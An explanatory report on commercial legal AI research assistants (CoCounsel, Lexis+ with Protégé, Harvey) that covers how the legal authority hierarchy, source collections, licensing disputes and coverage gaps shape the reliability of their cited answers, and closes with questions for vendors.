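# Commercial legal AI research tools: how their answers depend on the sources they search

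## How legal authority is ranked and how a research assistant uses it

A legal research assistant is a commercial product that answers lawyers' questions about the law. A lawyer types a question in ordinary English, and the product searches stored collections of law. A language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text, then writes a few paragraphs with links to cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Harvey are three of the main sellers.

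A judge will want to know which court or legislature each statement in such an answer comes from, and whether it still stands. A statement that settles a case in one state can be only a suggestion to a court in another. Much of the trouble with these products arises because search software and language models work on words, and the words of a legal document often give little clue to its rank.

### The layers of law

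Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, a study of legal research assistants, asked whether the Americans with Disabilities Act, in the Sixth Circuit, requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes it hard to commute. (The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.)

Several levels of law apply to that question. The Act is a statute, a law that Congress passed. The US Constitution ranks above it, and a court will refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. Regulations rank below the statute. They are the detailed rules that a government agency writes under powers the statute gives it. Case law consists of the written decisions in which judges have worked out what the Act's words mean for particular employees and employers. It has no fixed rank. A decision about the meaning of a statute stands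 until a higher court disagrees or Congress rewrites the statute, but Congress cannot undo a decision about the Constitution by passing an ordinary law. Individual courts also issue local rules on matters such as page limits and the form of papers. These rules don't concern disability, but a court may never hear the argument of a lawyer who overlooks one.

Each state adds a second hierarchy, with its own constitution, statutes, regulations and courts. The same employee may get a different answer under a state's disability statute than under the federal one. If the two statutes conflict, valid federal law prevails. Often they differ without conflicting, and the employer has to obey both.

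### Binding and persuasive authority

*Which Court is Binding* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) describes the federal courts as a hierarchy, with 94 district courts, where trials take place, at the bottom. Above them are 12 courts of appeals, each covering a region known as a circuit, and the Supreme Court is at the top. A thirteenth appeals court, the Federal Circuit, hears specialised matters such as patent appeals and oversees no district courts. The states run separate systems, and each state's highest court makes the final decision on what that state's law means.

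Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2017), an earlier version of the same handout, defines binding authority as law that a court must follow and persuasive authority as law that a court may follow but does not have to. According to Bintliff (2013), a court's decisions generally bind the courts below it in the same hierarchy. A federal appeals court's decisions therefore bind the district courts in its own circuit but are only persuasive for those in other circuits.

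If the Sixth Circuit rules in a published opinion that the Act does not require an employer to accommodate an employee's commute, a federal trial judge in Toledo, Ohio, must apply that ruling, even if the judge thinks it is wrong. A federal trial judge in Fort Wayne, Indiana, which is in the Seventh Circuit, may follow the ruling or decline to follow it, but must reject it if the Seventh Circuit has already ruled the other way. An Ohio state judge hearing a claim under the same Act need not follow the Sixth Circuit either, because federal appeals courts do not bind state courts. Only the Supreme Court, or Congress by changing the Act, could bind all three judges.

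When no binding decision exists on a question, lawyers call it a case of first impression. Jacksonville University's *Legal Research* explains that the law of other jurisdictions then serves as persuasive authority. A jurisdiction is the territory and court system whose law governs a question. An honest answer has to begin by saying that the governing court has not decided the question.

An opinion from the right court may still not be binding, because federal appeals courts label many of their decisions "unpublished". Boies Schiller Flexner's *Unpublished Opinions in Federal Litigation* (2015) explains that anyone can read these opinions online and that the label now means they are non-precedential. Gluck's *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2024) found that federal judges had resolved more than 87 percent of appeals this way over the previous five years, typically with abbreviated reasoning. Lawyers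 may still cite these decisions, even though they are not binding. Under the federal rule reprinted in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions* (2026), no court may forbid the citation of unpublished federal decisions issued since the start of 2007. The label matters much less for district courts, because no district court's decision binds another district court, whether it is published or not (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2015).

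Secondary sources rank below all of this because they explain the law but have no legal force of their own. Georgetown Law's *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority* (2018) lists treatises (long scholarly works on one field), legal encyclopedias, law review articles and Restatements (organised summaries of judge-made rules), and says that they never bind a court. Practice notes, the short how-to guides that legal publishers write for working lawyers, are also secondary sources. Lawyers often start with such sources because a treatise chapter can organise forty years of cases in ten pages. The chapter is also likely to contain the clearest sentence on the point, so a program that assembles answers from sentences is prone to use it.

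All of this describes the United States. In civil-law systems such as those of France and Germany, courts start from the legislature's code. Earlier decisions generally do not bind later courts as they do in the United States, although a settled line of rulings from a high court carries great weight in practice. Users of American products now encounter this difference more often. Neilson (2026) reported in *New CoCounsel capability puts global research into one place* that Thomson Reuters had added material from more than 100 countries and territories to its assistant.

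### The three product families

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of cases, statutes and regulations, and Practical Law, a library of practice notes and other guidance. It sells its AI products under the name CoCounsel. The company launched the fullest of them, CoCounsel Legal, in August 2025 together with Westlaw Advantage, which it said would be the last version of Westlaw, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters launches CoCounsel Legal with agentic AI and deep research capabilities* (2025). A CoCounsel Legal subscription now includes Westlaw Advantage and Practical Law's tools, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel plans for legal professionals*.

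LexisNexis, the other long-established publisher, introduced Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and renamed it Lexis+ with Protégé in the first quarter of 2026, though older material still uses the former name. Protégé is the assistant inside the product, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the company announced an expansion that lets users access, through one prompt box, its legal content, a firm's own documents and Shepard's, its service for checking how later courts have treated a case.

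Harvey is a software company, not a legal publisher. It launched in 2022 and had a valuation of $15.5 billion by September 2026 (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). It gets its legal material from others. Customers can pay extra for answers from LexisNexis or search a collection of public US court opinions.

### From question to cited answer

Each of these products retrieves documents from an index, which is a stored, searchable collection. When a user asks the commuting question, software searches the index by wording, by meaning, or by both. To search by meaning, it compares numerical representations of the text, so "travel to work" can match "commute". The software then adds a limited number of passages to the language model's input, along with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages and cites the documents they came from. Engineers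 call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a newer variant, agentic research, the model plans several searches, reads the results and searches again before it answers.

Harvey's help page *Ask LexisNexis* (2025) describes what happens when a user asks about US law. Harvey directs the question to the LexisNexis source and fills in a jurisdiction, which the user can change. The search settings also require a choice about whether to include unpublished cases. Protégé supplies the answer, with sources grouped into case law, statutes and regulations. Each source has a Shepard's signal beside it and opens in full text when clicked. Much of the ranking described above therefore appears to the user as settings and labels, and a user who does not know what "unpublished" means will leave that setting unchanged.

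A chatbot answering from memory skips the search. During training, a language model absorbs a compressed impression of its texts, and it later uses that impression to produce likely words. Magesh and colleagues give the example of asking for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's school segregation case. A model has met that year many times. For an obscure case it may have met nothing, and it can still produce a year that looks right. They compare this to a closed-book exam and RAG to an open-book one. (Many general chatbots can now search the web as well, in which case they are also taking the exam with books, though of much more mixed quality.)

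Vendors promote their products by emphasizing that the answers draw on legal sources. LexisNexis has described answers "grounded in the closed universe of authoritative content", and Thomson Reuters promises that CoCounsel links every source so that a lawyer can verify the answer before relying on it. This is an advantage because an answer from the model's memory may give the reader no source to check. But the model's training can still affect its answer when it receives retrieved passages. Magesh and colleagues point out that the training data may contain far more text supporting a general rule than supporting the exception in a retrieved passage, and the model may follow the general rule anyway.

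### How an answer goes wrong

"Hallucination" is the usual word for an AI system's false output, but the industry has used it loosely. According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to any plausible response that was completely false. LexisNexis advertised hallucination-free linked citations, which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

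Their own definition is wider and better suited to someone who has to sign a court filing. A response is a hallucination if it contains a false statement or falsely presents a source as supporting a statement. An answer is misgrounded if it cites a real source that does not support the statement. Their example is the correct statement that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case on police questioning. A correct answer with no citation counts as incomplete, not as a hallucination, because it contains no false claim about a source.

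Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it cites an opinion from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it summarises that opinion faithfully, because a lawyer needs support from the law that governs the case. Many computer scientists would call the same answer grounded, since it matches the document that the model received. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a shorter account by the same team, argues that misgrounded answers may be more harmful than invented cases. That seems right, because looking up an invented case is usually enough to expose it, whereas someone has to read a misgrounded source with the question in mind to notice the problem.

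An answer can fail at five points: a missing source, the wrong jurisdiction, an outdated source, a failed retrieval or a misread source.

A search cannot find a source that the index does not hold. Harvey's *US Case Law* (2026) describes the company's own collection, which consists of more than nine million court opinions. Someone who searches only that collection for a federal regulation will find the regulation only where a judge quoted it. The answer can still read smoothly, because the model writes from whatever passages it has.

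Search results can include cases from the wrong jurisdiction because most search systems measure relevance at least partly by how closely a text resembles the question. An Indiana opinion on commuting may resemble it as closely as an Ohio opinion does. Harvey's case law collection covers all US courts unless the user sets a filter, which is useful for a survey of national trends but risky for a brief filed in Ohio.

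Outdated sources can be hard to spot. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion restrictions, it gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey* itself. *Reynolds* described the *Casey* test, and no court had overturned it, so a reader who checked only whether the cited case still stood would have missed the error.

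Retrieval fails when the index holds the right document but the search does not return it. In an example from Harvey's help page for the LexisNexis link, a question about *United States v. Sorensen* succeeds if the user types the correct citation, 134 F.4th 493, but fails if the user types page 400 instead, even though the opinion is in the collection both times. Correcting or rewording a question can fix this kind of failure, but it cannot find a document that the index lacks. The two problems can look identical to the user.

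Finally, the model can misinterpret the search results. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from a federal court in Virginia. The search seems to have matched the name Luther, so this was partly a retrieval failure. But the model also attributed the opinion to Wilgarten, even though its own summary suggested that a Judge Ellis had written it. Judge Leonie Brinkema actually wrote the opinion, which involved an earlier decision by Ellis.

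## Establishing which sources a product searches

A lawyer may not know which collection an assistant searches, and one such misunderstanding came out in a Los Angeles court. A fire damaged Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga's house in Carson, California, in 2020, and a lawsuit against State Farm and others followed. On August 7, 2026, the homeowner's lawyers told the court that they could not find cases cited in State Farm's filings. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reported that the insurer's lawyers then admitted that AI had generated them. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that a review by their firm, Musick, Peeler & Garrett, found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and quotations that were not in the cited decisions.

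The lawyer who had used the AI thought she was being careful by choosing Irys, a product built for legal work. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and ran its own citation check. Irys' current documentation describes a search of CourtListener, a free online collection of court opinions, and a separate Cite Check function. The company also advertises that customers don't need a Westlaw subscription.

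As Brinsa points out, none of this proves which version or features the lawyer had in front of her. Nor does the choice of collection explain the invented cases, since CourtListener holds real ones. Her belief probably mattered more for what it led her to skip: AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026) records that she failed to verify some of the citations. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions. A judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, which, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, is one cent below the level that triggers a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California. (*Lacey v. State Farm*, another dispute over false AI citations, is a different case.)

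### What the vendors' documentation settles

A product's question box looks much the same whatever sources it searches. The vendor's documentation is a better guide, but a buyer also has to check the firm's own contract and settings.

A CoCounsel Legal subscription includes Westlaw and Practical Law, but a particular search may cover less. According to Thomson Reuters' *Common questions about Knowledge Search*, the firm's Knowledge Manager controls which content sources are available in Knowledge Search, a CoCounsel feature. The subscription is confirmed automatically for some sources, but users must sign in to others. A user whose account the Knowledge Manager has not set up may find no sources. Users can also add or remove sources for themselves, so two colleagues who type the same question may search different collections.

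The LexisNexis sources available in Lexis+ differ from those available in Harvey. Muljadi (2025), a LexisNexis vice president, explained in *The Future of Legal AI* that subscribers who continue their work in Lexis+ can reach secondary sources, the company's Practical Guidance notes, news and analytics. The company had not integrated any of these into Harvey, where its assistant answers from primary law (cases, statutes and regulations). Even within Lexis+, a firm that can open an employment law treatise it pays for still needs to ask whether Protégé searches that treatise before answering.

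Harvey owns less content, so its customers combine several sources. Its collection of US court opinions comes at no extra cost. For statutes and regulations, Harvey points users to a separate public US source and to web search. LexisNexis content is a paid add-on, and Harvey warns that firms that already subscribe to LexisNexis must still buy the add-on.

| Product or source | What it offers | Who chooses what a question searches | Extra purchase or sign-in |
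|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel Legal | Westlaw Advantage, Practical Law's tools, other sources through Knowledge Search | In Knowledge Search, the Knowledge Manager and then the user; ask Thomson Reuters about other defaults | Some Knowledge Search sources need their own sign-in |
| Lexis+ with Protégé | US primary law, Shepard's, secondary sources, Practical Guidance, news, analytics | Ask LexisNexis which collections Protégé searches by default | Ask for each collection |
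| Harvey: US Case Law | Federal and state court opinions | The user | None |
| Harvey: Ask LexisNexis | US primary law with Shepard's signals | Harvey proposes it for questions on US law; the user can change the filters | Paid add-on, even for LexisNexis subscribers |
| Harvey: regional sources and web search | Public and commercial collections by country; the web | The user, with at most two sources per prompt | Ask for each commercial source |

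### One question through Harvey

If a firm has bought the LexisNexis add-on and a lawyer asks Harvey whether an employer in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate an employee's difficult commute, Harvey suggests the LexisNexis source and the jurisdiction. For more control, the lawyer can select the source first and set the filters by hand. According to Harvey, the choices include civil or criminal cases, and either all jurisdictions or up to three jurisdiction filters. A survey of four states might take two filtered searches or one search of all jurisdictions.

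Harvey then prepares the question for LexisNexis. In its October 2025 release notes, Harvey mentions "improved query formatting" but doesn't explain what changed. Some rewriting is hard to avoid, because a follow-up such as "what about part-time staff?" doesn't identify the statute to search for. But rewriting could also remove the words "in the Sixth Circuit", and the lawyer would then get a good answer to a broader question.

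LexisNexis then does the research and writes the answer. When it and Harvey announced their alliance in June 2025, LexisNexis (2025) said that its own fine-tuned models, which are language models given extra training for a particular job, would generate the replies inside its own systems. Those systems also use stored information about how cases relate to one another. A firm that chose Harvey for the quality of its models is therefore using LexisNexis's models for this step.

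The companies have described the collection slightly differently. The June announcement named case law and statutes. Harvey's *Introducing Ask LexisNexis®* (2025), published in August, added administrative codes and agency decisions, while the October help page lists cases, statutes and regulations. A lawyer in a field such as immigration, where agency decisions make up much of the law, should ask whether the collection includes them.

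The reply then appears on Harvey's screen. A user without a LexisNexis login can read a cited case but cannot follow its links or see its full history. Muljadi explains that the full Shepard's report, which lists later decisions that cite the case, is also limited to LexisNexis subscribers. A firm that has bought only the add-on may therefore see a warning sign on a case but have to look elsewhere for the reason.

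The lawyer can then ask Harvey to turn the answer into a memo in the same thread. Harvey's AI drafts the memo, so although the first answer is based on LexisNexis' research, some sentences in the memo may not be.

Harvey's *Knowledge Sources* still listed Ask LexisNexis in June 2026, beside the company's own US Case Law. In August 2025 Harvey described the feature as an open beta for all its users, but by October it was a paid extra. Harvey's plans have also shifted from its founders' earlier talk of building their own research product with OpenAI. When LawSites asked how the LexisNexis alliance fitted with that, chief executive Winston Weinberg replied that the company would need to "both build and partner". A buyer in late 2026 should get the current terms from Harvey rather than rely on the launch material.

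### Other countries, the web and the model's memory

In February 2026, Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* reported that the company had more than 400 international data sources and served customers in more than 60 countries. According to Harvey, a single release added over 150 sources, more than 70 of which had previously been open only to early testers.

These counts are a poor guide to depth because the sources differ widely in kind. Some come from commercial publishers, such as FromCounsel in the UK and Wolters Kluwer in New Zealand. The European edition of Harvey's *Knowledge Sources* adds Gyldendal Rettsdata, which covers Norway's primary law. Across its localized sources, Harvey describes using a mix of public APIs (which let one program request data from another), targeted web searches and software that extracts data. A lawyer who selects a country may be searching a publisher's edited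 database or a government website, and the two can differ greatly in how complete and current they are.

Harvey also limits each prompt to two sources, within which users can choose particular data sources, according to its *Regional Knowledge Sources Overview*. If a contract dispute involves England, Norway and New Zealand, and each country's law is in a separate source, the lawyer needs at least two prompts and has to combine the results.

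Harvey lists web search as a separate source, but also uses it to reach some of the other sources on the list. A user who selects what looks like a legal database may therefore receive web results. This is often harmless for statutes, since legislatures publish their laws online, but a search may instead return a superseded version or a law firm's summary.

The model also keeps what it learned in training, whichever sources the user selects. Harvey's own tests suggest that this knowledge has become more useful. On BigLaw Bench, its set of legal tasks, scores rose from 60 percent for models such as GPT-4o to 90 percent for GPT-5 and its contemporaries. One task tested the hearsay rule, which restricts evidence of what people said outside court. Models had to separate statements that do not count as hearsay from hearsay that is admissible anyway. Many early models confused or reversed the two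 groups. Harvey reports that most models now get them right, especially when they can check the web.

Hearsay questions are well suited to a model answering from its training, because textbooks have repeated the categories for decades, but a model cannot have learned a Sixth Circuit ruling that came out after its training ended. The buyer therefore needs to know what an assistant, including CoCounsel and Protégé, does when the chosen sources return nothing useful. It could report that it found nothing, extend the search to the web or let the model answer from its training. Each would be reasonable for some questions, provided the user can see which one happened.

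### Why the collections differ

Anyone may copy a US court opinion, so in principle every company could have the same opinions, but publishers own what their editors add. On Westlaw, these additions include headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it describes, and a system of topics and "Key Numbers" sorts opinions by subject.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up founded by three University of Toronto students, built a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. It already had access to about ten million opinions but lacked examples from which the software could learn which passages answer which questions. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands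 of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection. It also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS's software returned existing passages and did not generate new text.

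Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of "merger", the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force, because Thomson Reuters tells its editors generally to follow the court's language, and a point of law may allow few accurate wordings. But the trial court reviewed 2,830 headnotes and ruled on only 2,243, where the memo questions closely matched the headnote and differed clearly from the opinion. This suggests that the editors had found their own wording for those headnotes.

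The ruling leaves competitors free to collect every opinion and write their own headnotes, but it makes training a rival search engine on Westlaw's headnotes much riskier. CoCounsel and Harvey may have the same Ohio opinion, but Harvey would need a licence to use Westlaw's headnote to help find it.

The opinions themselves also cost money to gather and keep current. In 2017 ROSS licensed the case law database of the research company Casemaker for $900,000, plus $50,000 a year for new decisions, according to Ambrogi's *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (2026). Casemaker later merged with Fastcase, and Fastcase merged with vLex, which combined data that the three companies used to sell separately. Clio, which sells software for running law firms, then bought the combined company for $1 billion in a deal that closed in November 2025, according to LawSites' *Fastcase Files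 Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025).

ROSS, which shut down in January 2021, now wants to reopen and has asked Clio to resume the updates. Clio refused, and in October 2026 asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it owes ROSS nothing further. ROSS argues that the parties only paused the contract and that it runs until 2029. Clio replies that ROSS stopped paying in 2020 and then went silent for more than five years. Ambrogi notes that Clio is not challenging ROSS's rights in the older cases. But a research tool that ran on those alone would be dangerous, because its collection would include *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* but not the 2022 decision that overruled it.

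Alexi, a legal AI company in Toronto, stopped receiving new US court opinions from Fastcase while its licence was in dispute. The licence, agreed in December 2021, covered US case law with daily updates. It allowed use for "internal research purposes" and prohibited commercial or competing uses. In its complaint, Fastcase (2025) interprets this as allowing Alexi's staff lawyers to research memos for clients. Alexi later launched a chat product that lets customers ask questions themselves and open the full text of cases.

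According to LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026), Alexi responds that only its software searches the data and that the contract never required a human researcher. It adds that Fastcase knew Alexi was selling AI-written memos, so a ban on every commercial use would have made the licence pointless. Alexi also alleges an ulterior motive. The contract gave any future buyer of Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's entire back collection, and Alexi says Clio saw this as a threat to the value of what it was acquiring. Fastcase and Clio deny this and say that motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

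Alexi seems to have the stronger argument about commercial use, since Fastcase knew it was dealing with a business. Showing customers the full text of cases is harder to describe as internal research. The parties have blacked out so much of the court record that an outsider can't be confident about either point.

LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that Fastcase stopped the daily updates on December 3, 2025, and that the court refused an emergency request to restore Alexi's access. The judge scheduled a hearing on the contract for July 8, 2026. Unless Alexi found another supplier, its collection stopped growing when the updates ended, and customers could not have known this from the wording of its answers. Harvey's LexisNexis answers also depend on a contract, and the two companies sell competing assistants.

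Acquisitions can also take a product off the market. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* describes a lawsuit in which a California law firm accuses Thomson Reuters of buying the AI research company Casetext for $650 million and closing its platform to remove a competitor.

Open collections avoid part of this problem. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation that runs CourtListener, announced in August 2026 that Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal could connect to it. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside data. Whiston (2026) writes in *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* that an AI agent can use the link to search case law, federal court filings, oral argument transcripts and the network of citations between cases. Irys' documentation also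 names CourtListener, so two quite different products can draw on the same opinions. However, Free Law Project describes only court material, so a firm that wants commercial treatises or Westlaw's headnotes still has to pay a publisher.

### Questions for the vendor

A sales demonstration rarely settles these points, and the answers are most useful in the contract or an attachment to it.

1. Which named collections does the assistant search by default for a question about US law, and which must a user switch on? "Authoritative content" is not an answer.
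2. Which of them does the firm's subscription include, and which need another purchase or login?
3. Does the product connect to the firm's existing Westlaw or Lexis subscription? If it does, can the assistant search the full text there, or does it only provide links?
4. Who owns each collection? If the vendor licenses it, when does the licence end, does it clearly permit this use, and what happens if the owner stops supplying updates?
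5. On what date did each collection last receive new material?
6. Whose language model writes the answer, and can the user see the question in the form in which the search system received it?
7. If the selected sources contain nothing useful, does the assistant report that, search the web or answer from the model's memory? How does the screen show the difference?
8. Does "citation check" mean that the case exists, that the quotation is accurate or that the case is still good law? Does it run automatically?
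9. How much notice will the vendor give before any of these answers changes?

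## Finding what the index leaves out

A vendor can answer those questions in good faith and still be wrong about its own index. For *Missing Decisions*, a study of the federal appeals courts, McAlister (2021) asked the large legal publishers in 2019 how complete their collections were. LexisNexis replied that a user should expect to find all of those courts' opinions online, published and unpublished. Thomson Reuters replied that unpublished decisions from every circuit had been available since 2013. McAlister counted a year's decisions and found that more than a quarter were missing from each company's database.

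A lawyer who searched Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law for pepper-spray cases from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, would not have found *Jones v. Gelb*. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground with his arms and legs in restraints, soon after knee surgery. In March 2017 the court revived his claim in a decision of more than 1,000 words, holding that a jury could find the force malicious.

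The lawyer would also have had little reason to suspect a gap. A research assistant could have produced a well-organised answer from other real cases, and looking up those citations would not have revealed that a case was missing.

No index contains all the law, because too many bodies make it. Courts, agencies, cities and tribes each publish in their own way, some charge for copies, and publishers mostly collect what is cheap to collect.

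### How appellate decisions go missing

McAlister traces the federal gap to the labels that courts put on their decisions. A 2002 law requires every federal court to post its "written opinions" free on its website, but the courts decide which decisions count as opinions. The First Circuit posts the rulings it calls opinions but issues many others as "judgments", which outsiders can get only through PACER, the federal courts' online records system. PACER charges ten cents a page and has no keyword search. The publishers get decisions mainly from the courts' free pages, and seem to pay for the rest only when a customer asks for a particular document.

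To measure the result, McAlister took the total that each court reported for "merits" decisions, which resolve an appeal on more than procedural grounds. She then compared it with the number she found by searching each database for the same court and the same twelve months.

| Courts and year (to September 30) | Decisions reported | Westlaw results | Lexis results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve regional circuits, 2017 | 34,045 | 24,446 | 24,826 |
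| First Circuit, 2017 | 904 | 507 | 493 |
| D.C. Circuit, 2017 | 481 | 526 | 917 |
| All twelve regional circuits, 2018 | 31,408 | 24,425 | 33,528 |
| First Circuit, 2018 | 760 | 388 | 334 |
| Ninth Circuit, 2018 | 7,386 | 5,867 | 11,546 |

The comparison is rough and overstates the databases' coverage, because the search results included duplicates and minor procedural orders. This is also why Lexis could return more results than there were decisions. Its 2018 total looks like full coverage only because thousands of surplus Ninth Circuit documents offset a shortage elsewhere.

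In *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, Rantanen objected to using summary totals and instead matched individual case files at the Federal Circuit, which McAlister had left out. Of the appeals filed there in 2015, 31 percent had no final document on the court's website. Most of those were cases that the appellant had dropped or let lapse, and only sixteen were unposted rulings on the substance of an appeal. So the problem is much smaller in some courts than in others. But many of the Federal Circuit's unposted rulings concerned whether the court could hear an appeal at all or whether someone had filed it too late, so a lawyer researching those questions would have fewer rulings to search.

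McAlister (2023) later did her own case-by-case matching in *Bottom-Rung Appeals* and found a larger gap. Bloomberg Law, whose coverage resembled that of Lexis, appeared to lack 7,117 of 18,182 merits decisions (39 percent) from the first half of 2017. About 510 of the missing decisions came from a mass lawsuit over the drug Fosamax, in which a single published opinion had settled all the appeals. Without them, the share is about 37 percent.

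Some types of case were overrepresented among the missing decisions. Prisoners or criminal defendants had brought 79 percent of the missing unpublished cases, and adding immigration cases raised the share to 85 percent. Kagan, Gill and Marouf had already found in *Invisible Adjudication* (2018) that Westlaw held almost none of the immigration rulings they sought, and that Lexis held more but still lacked many.

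Nearly all the missing decisions are unpublished and therefore not binding precedent. McAlister read 253 missing First Circuit decisions and found that about 90 percent simply upheld the ruling below, and half were no longer than 140 words. A lawyer who handles commercial contracts can reasonably do without them, but a prisoner's lawyer would want the 25 that set aside a ruling or sent a case back.

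The figures are also old. Rantanen's 31 percent is for appeals filed in 2015, and McAlister's counts are for 2017 and 2018. McAlister makes no claim about coverage today. The PACER paywall is still there. Fix the Court (2026), an advocacy group, has welcomed a Senate bill that would replace PACER with a free system and give each unsealed filing a permanent web address, but the bill has not become law.

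### Gaps elsewhere

Legal databases can also omit binding decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Dark Law* (2019) describes three published precedents of the Michigan Court of Appeals on protection orders, including the state's two leading cases on how far such orders can restrict speech. A federal statute forbids states to put online information likely to identify or locate a person whom such an order protects. The Michigan court therefore kept these opinions off its usual web page, although they were still binding. Westlaw followed the website and left out all three, even though its owner printed the official volumes containing them, and Lexis lacked two. The problem was fixed within a week of the article, which suggests that nobody had noticed it earlier.

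State trial courts are a much larger gap. Free Law Project's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that PACER gathers federal filings and dockets (running lists of everything filed and decided in a case) in one place, but the vast majority of cases are in state courts, which have no equivalent. Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) reports almost half a billion federal records. Its *State Court Cases and Filings* describes the state collection as "not yet complete" and limits the work for 2026 to the high and appellate courts of California, New York, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, which leaves out trial courts.

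Even its collection is missing some recent opinions. Price (2026), in *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law*, reports that the books Harvard digitised stop in 2018, and that the organisation was scanning later volumes to add opinions that its automatic collection from court websites had missed.

Commercial companies have gone further with trial courts. Trellis, which sells state trial court data, says those courts handle 98 percent of US civil litigation. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Having Already Launched a Claude Connector, Trellis Extends AI Access* (2026), the company advertises coverage of more than 3,500 courts in 45 states. Bloomberg Law advertises coverage of more than 1,800 state courts in *How AI Is Changing Court Docket Search for Litigators and Law Librarians*. A buyer can't tell from a count of courts which documents the company has from each. In *Finding court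 records*, a law librarian's column in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, Penn notes that some Michigan courts deliver documents by email, while ordering in person still works best at others.

Agencies issue decisions, which settle individual disputes, and guidance (manuals, letters, answers to common questions), which explains how officials read the rules. LexisNexis' *Lexis+ AI Faculty Resources* lists agency decisions among the assistant's content, but doesn't mention agency guidance, municipal ordinances or tribal law. The list ends with a promise of more, so a buyer should ask about each of these rather than assume it is absent. Guidance is awkward to collect because, as the court-reporting company Steno points out in *What AI Doesn't Tell You*, much of it sits in PDF files deep inside agency websites.

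City and county ordinances govern zoning, short-term rentals and, in some places, rent. An assistant that has only the state statute may correctly tell a landlord that state law allows a rent increase, but miss that the city forbids it. The United States also recognises more than 570 tribes, many with their own codes and courts, and a contract with a tribal business may fall under tribal law. Coverage of a smaller foreign country's national law can have similar gaps if its courts publish few rulings or publish them only in the local language.

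Neither buying more access nor using better software will add sealed documents to the index. Very recent documents are usually added eventually, but the delay matters most when checking whether older law is still valid.

Claims of complete coverage can leave out whole categories of cases. LawNext's *Legal Research Startup Midpage Passes Threshold As It Achieves Full Case Coverage* (2025) reported that the research company Midpage had reached "everything that is important", with more than ten million cases. The main gaps were federal criminal cases at trial level and the state trial courts. That description is fair for many appellate questions, but a criminal defence lawyer would probably disagree with it. One Midpage page now describes the dataset as Midpage's collection of all US case law and regulations. Another, Midpage's *Data for Lawyers*, is more useful to a buyer because it lists gaps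 in some bankruptcy courts and shows that trial decisions come from only some states. It adds that statutes and regulations are available on the company's own site but not through its connector for outside AI tools, so two lawyers using Midpage data may be searching different bodies of law.

### What an empty search proves

Suppose a lawyer in Boston had asked an assistant whether the First Circuit had ever considered the use of pepper spray on a restrained prisoner, and the index lacked *Jones*. The best reply would be the modest, true statement that a search of the named collection found no First Circuit decision on the question.

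The assistant might instead answer from weaker sources. In *Jones*, the First Circuit cited decisions from the Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits, so an answer based on those could be quite good. But it would be misleading if it omitted that they come from other circuits and that the search found nothing closer. The assistant could also use a treatise or a law firm's blog, though these are poorer substitutes.

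The worst reply would be that the First Circuit has never considered the question. It would treat a gap in the index as a fact about the law, and here it would be false. There may be no *binding* First Circuit decision, since *Jones* was unpublished, but that is a narrower claim. The error is easy to make because the sentence sounds like what lawyers ordinarily write after a long search.

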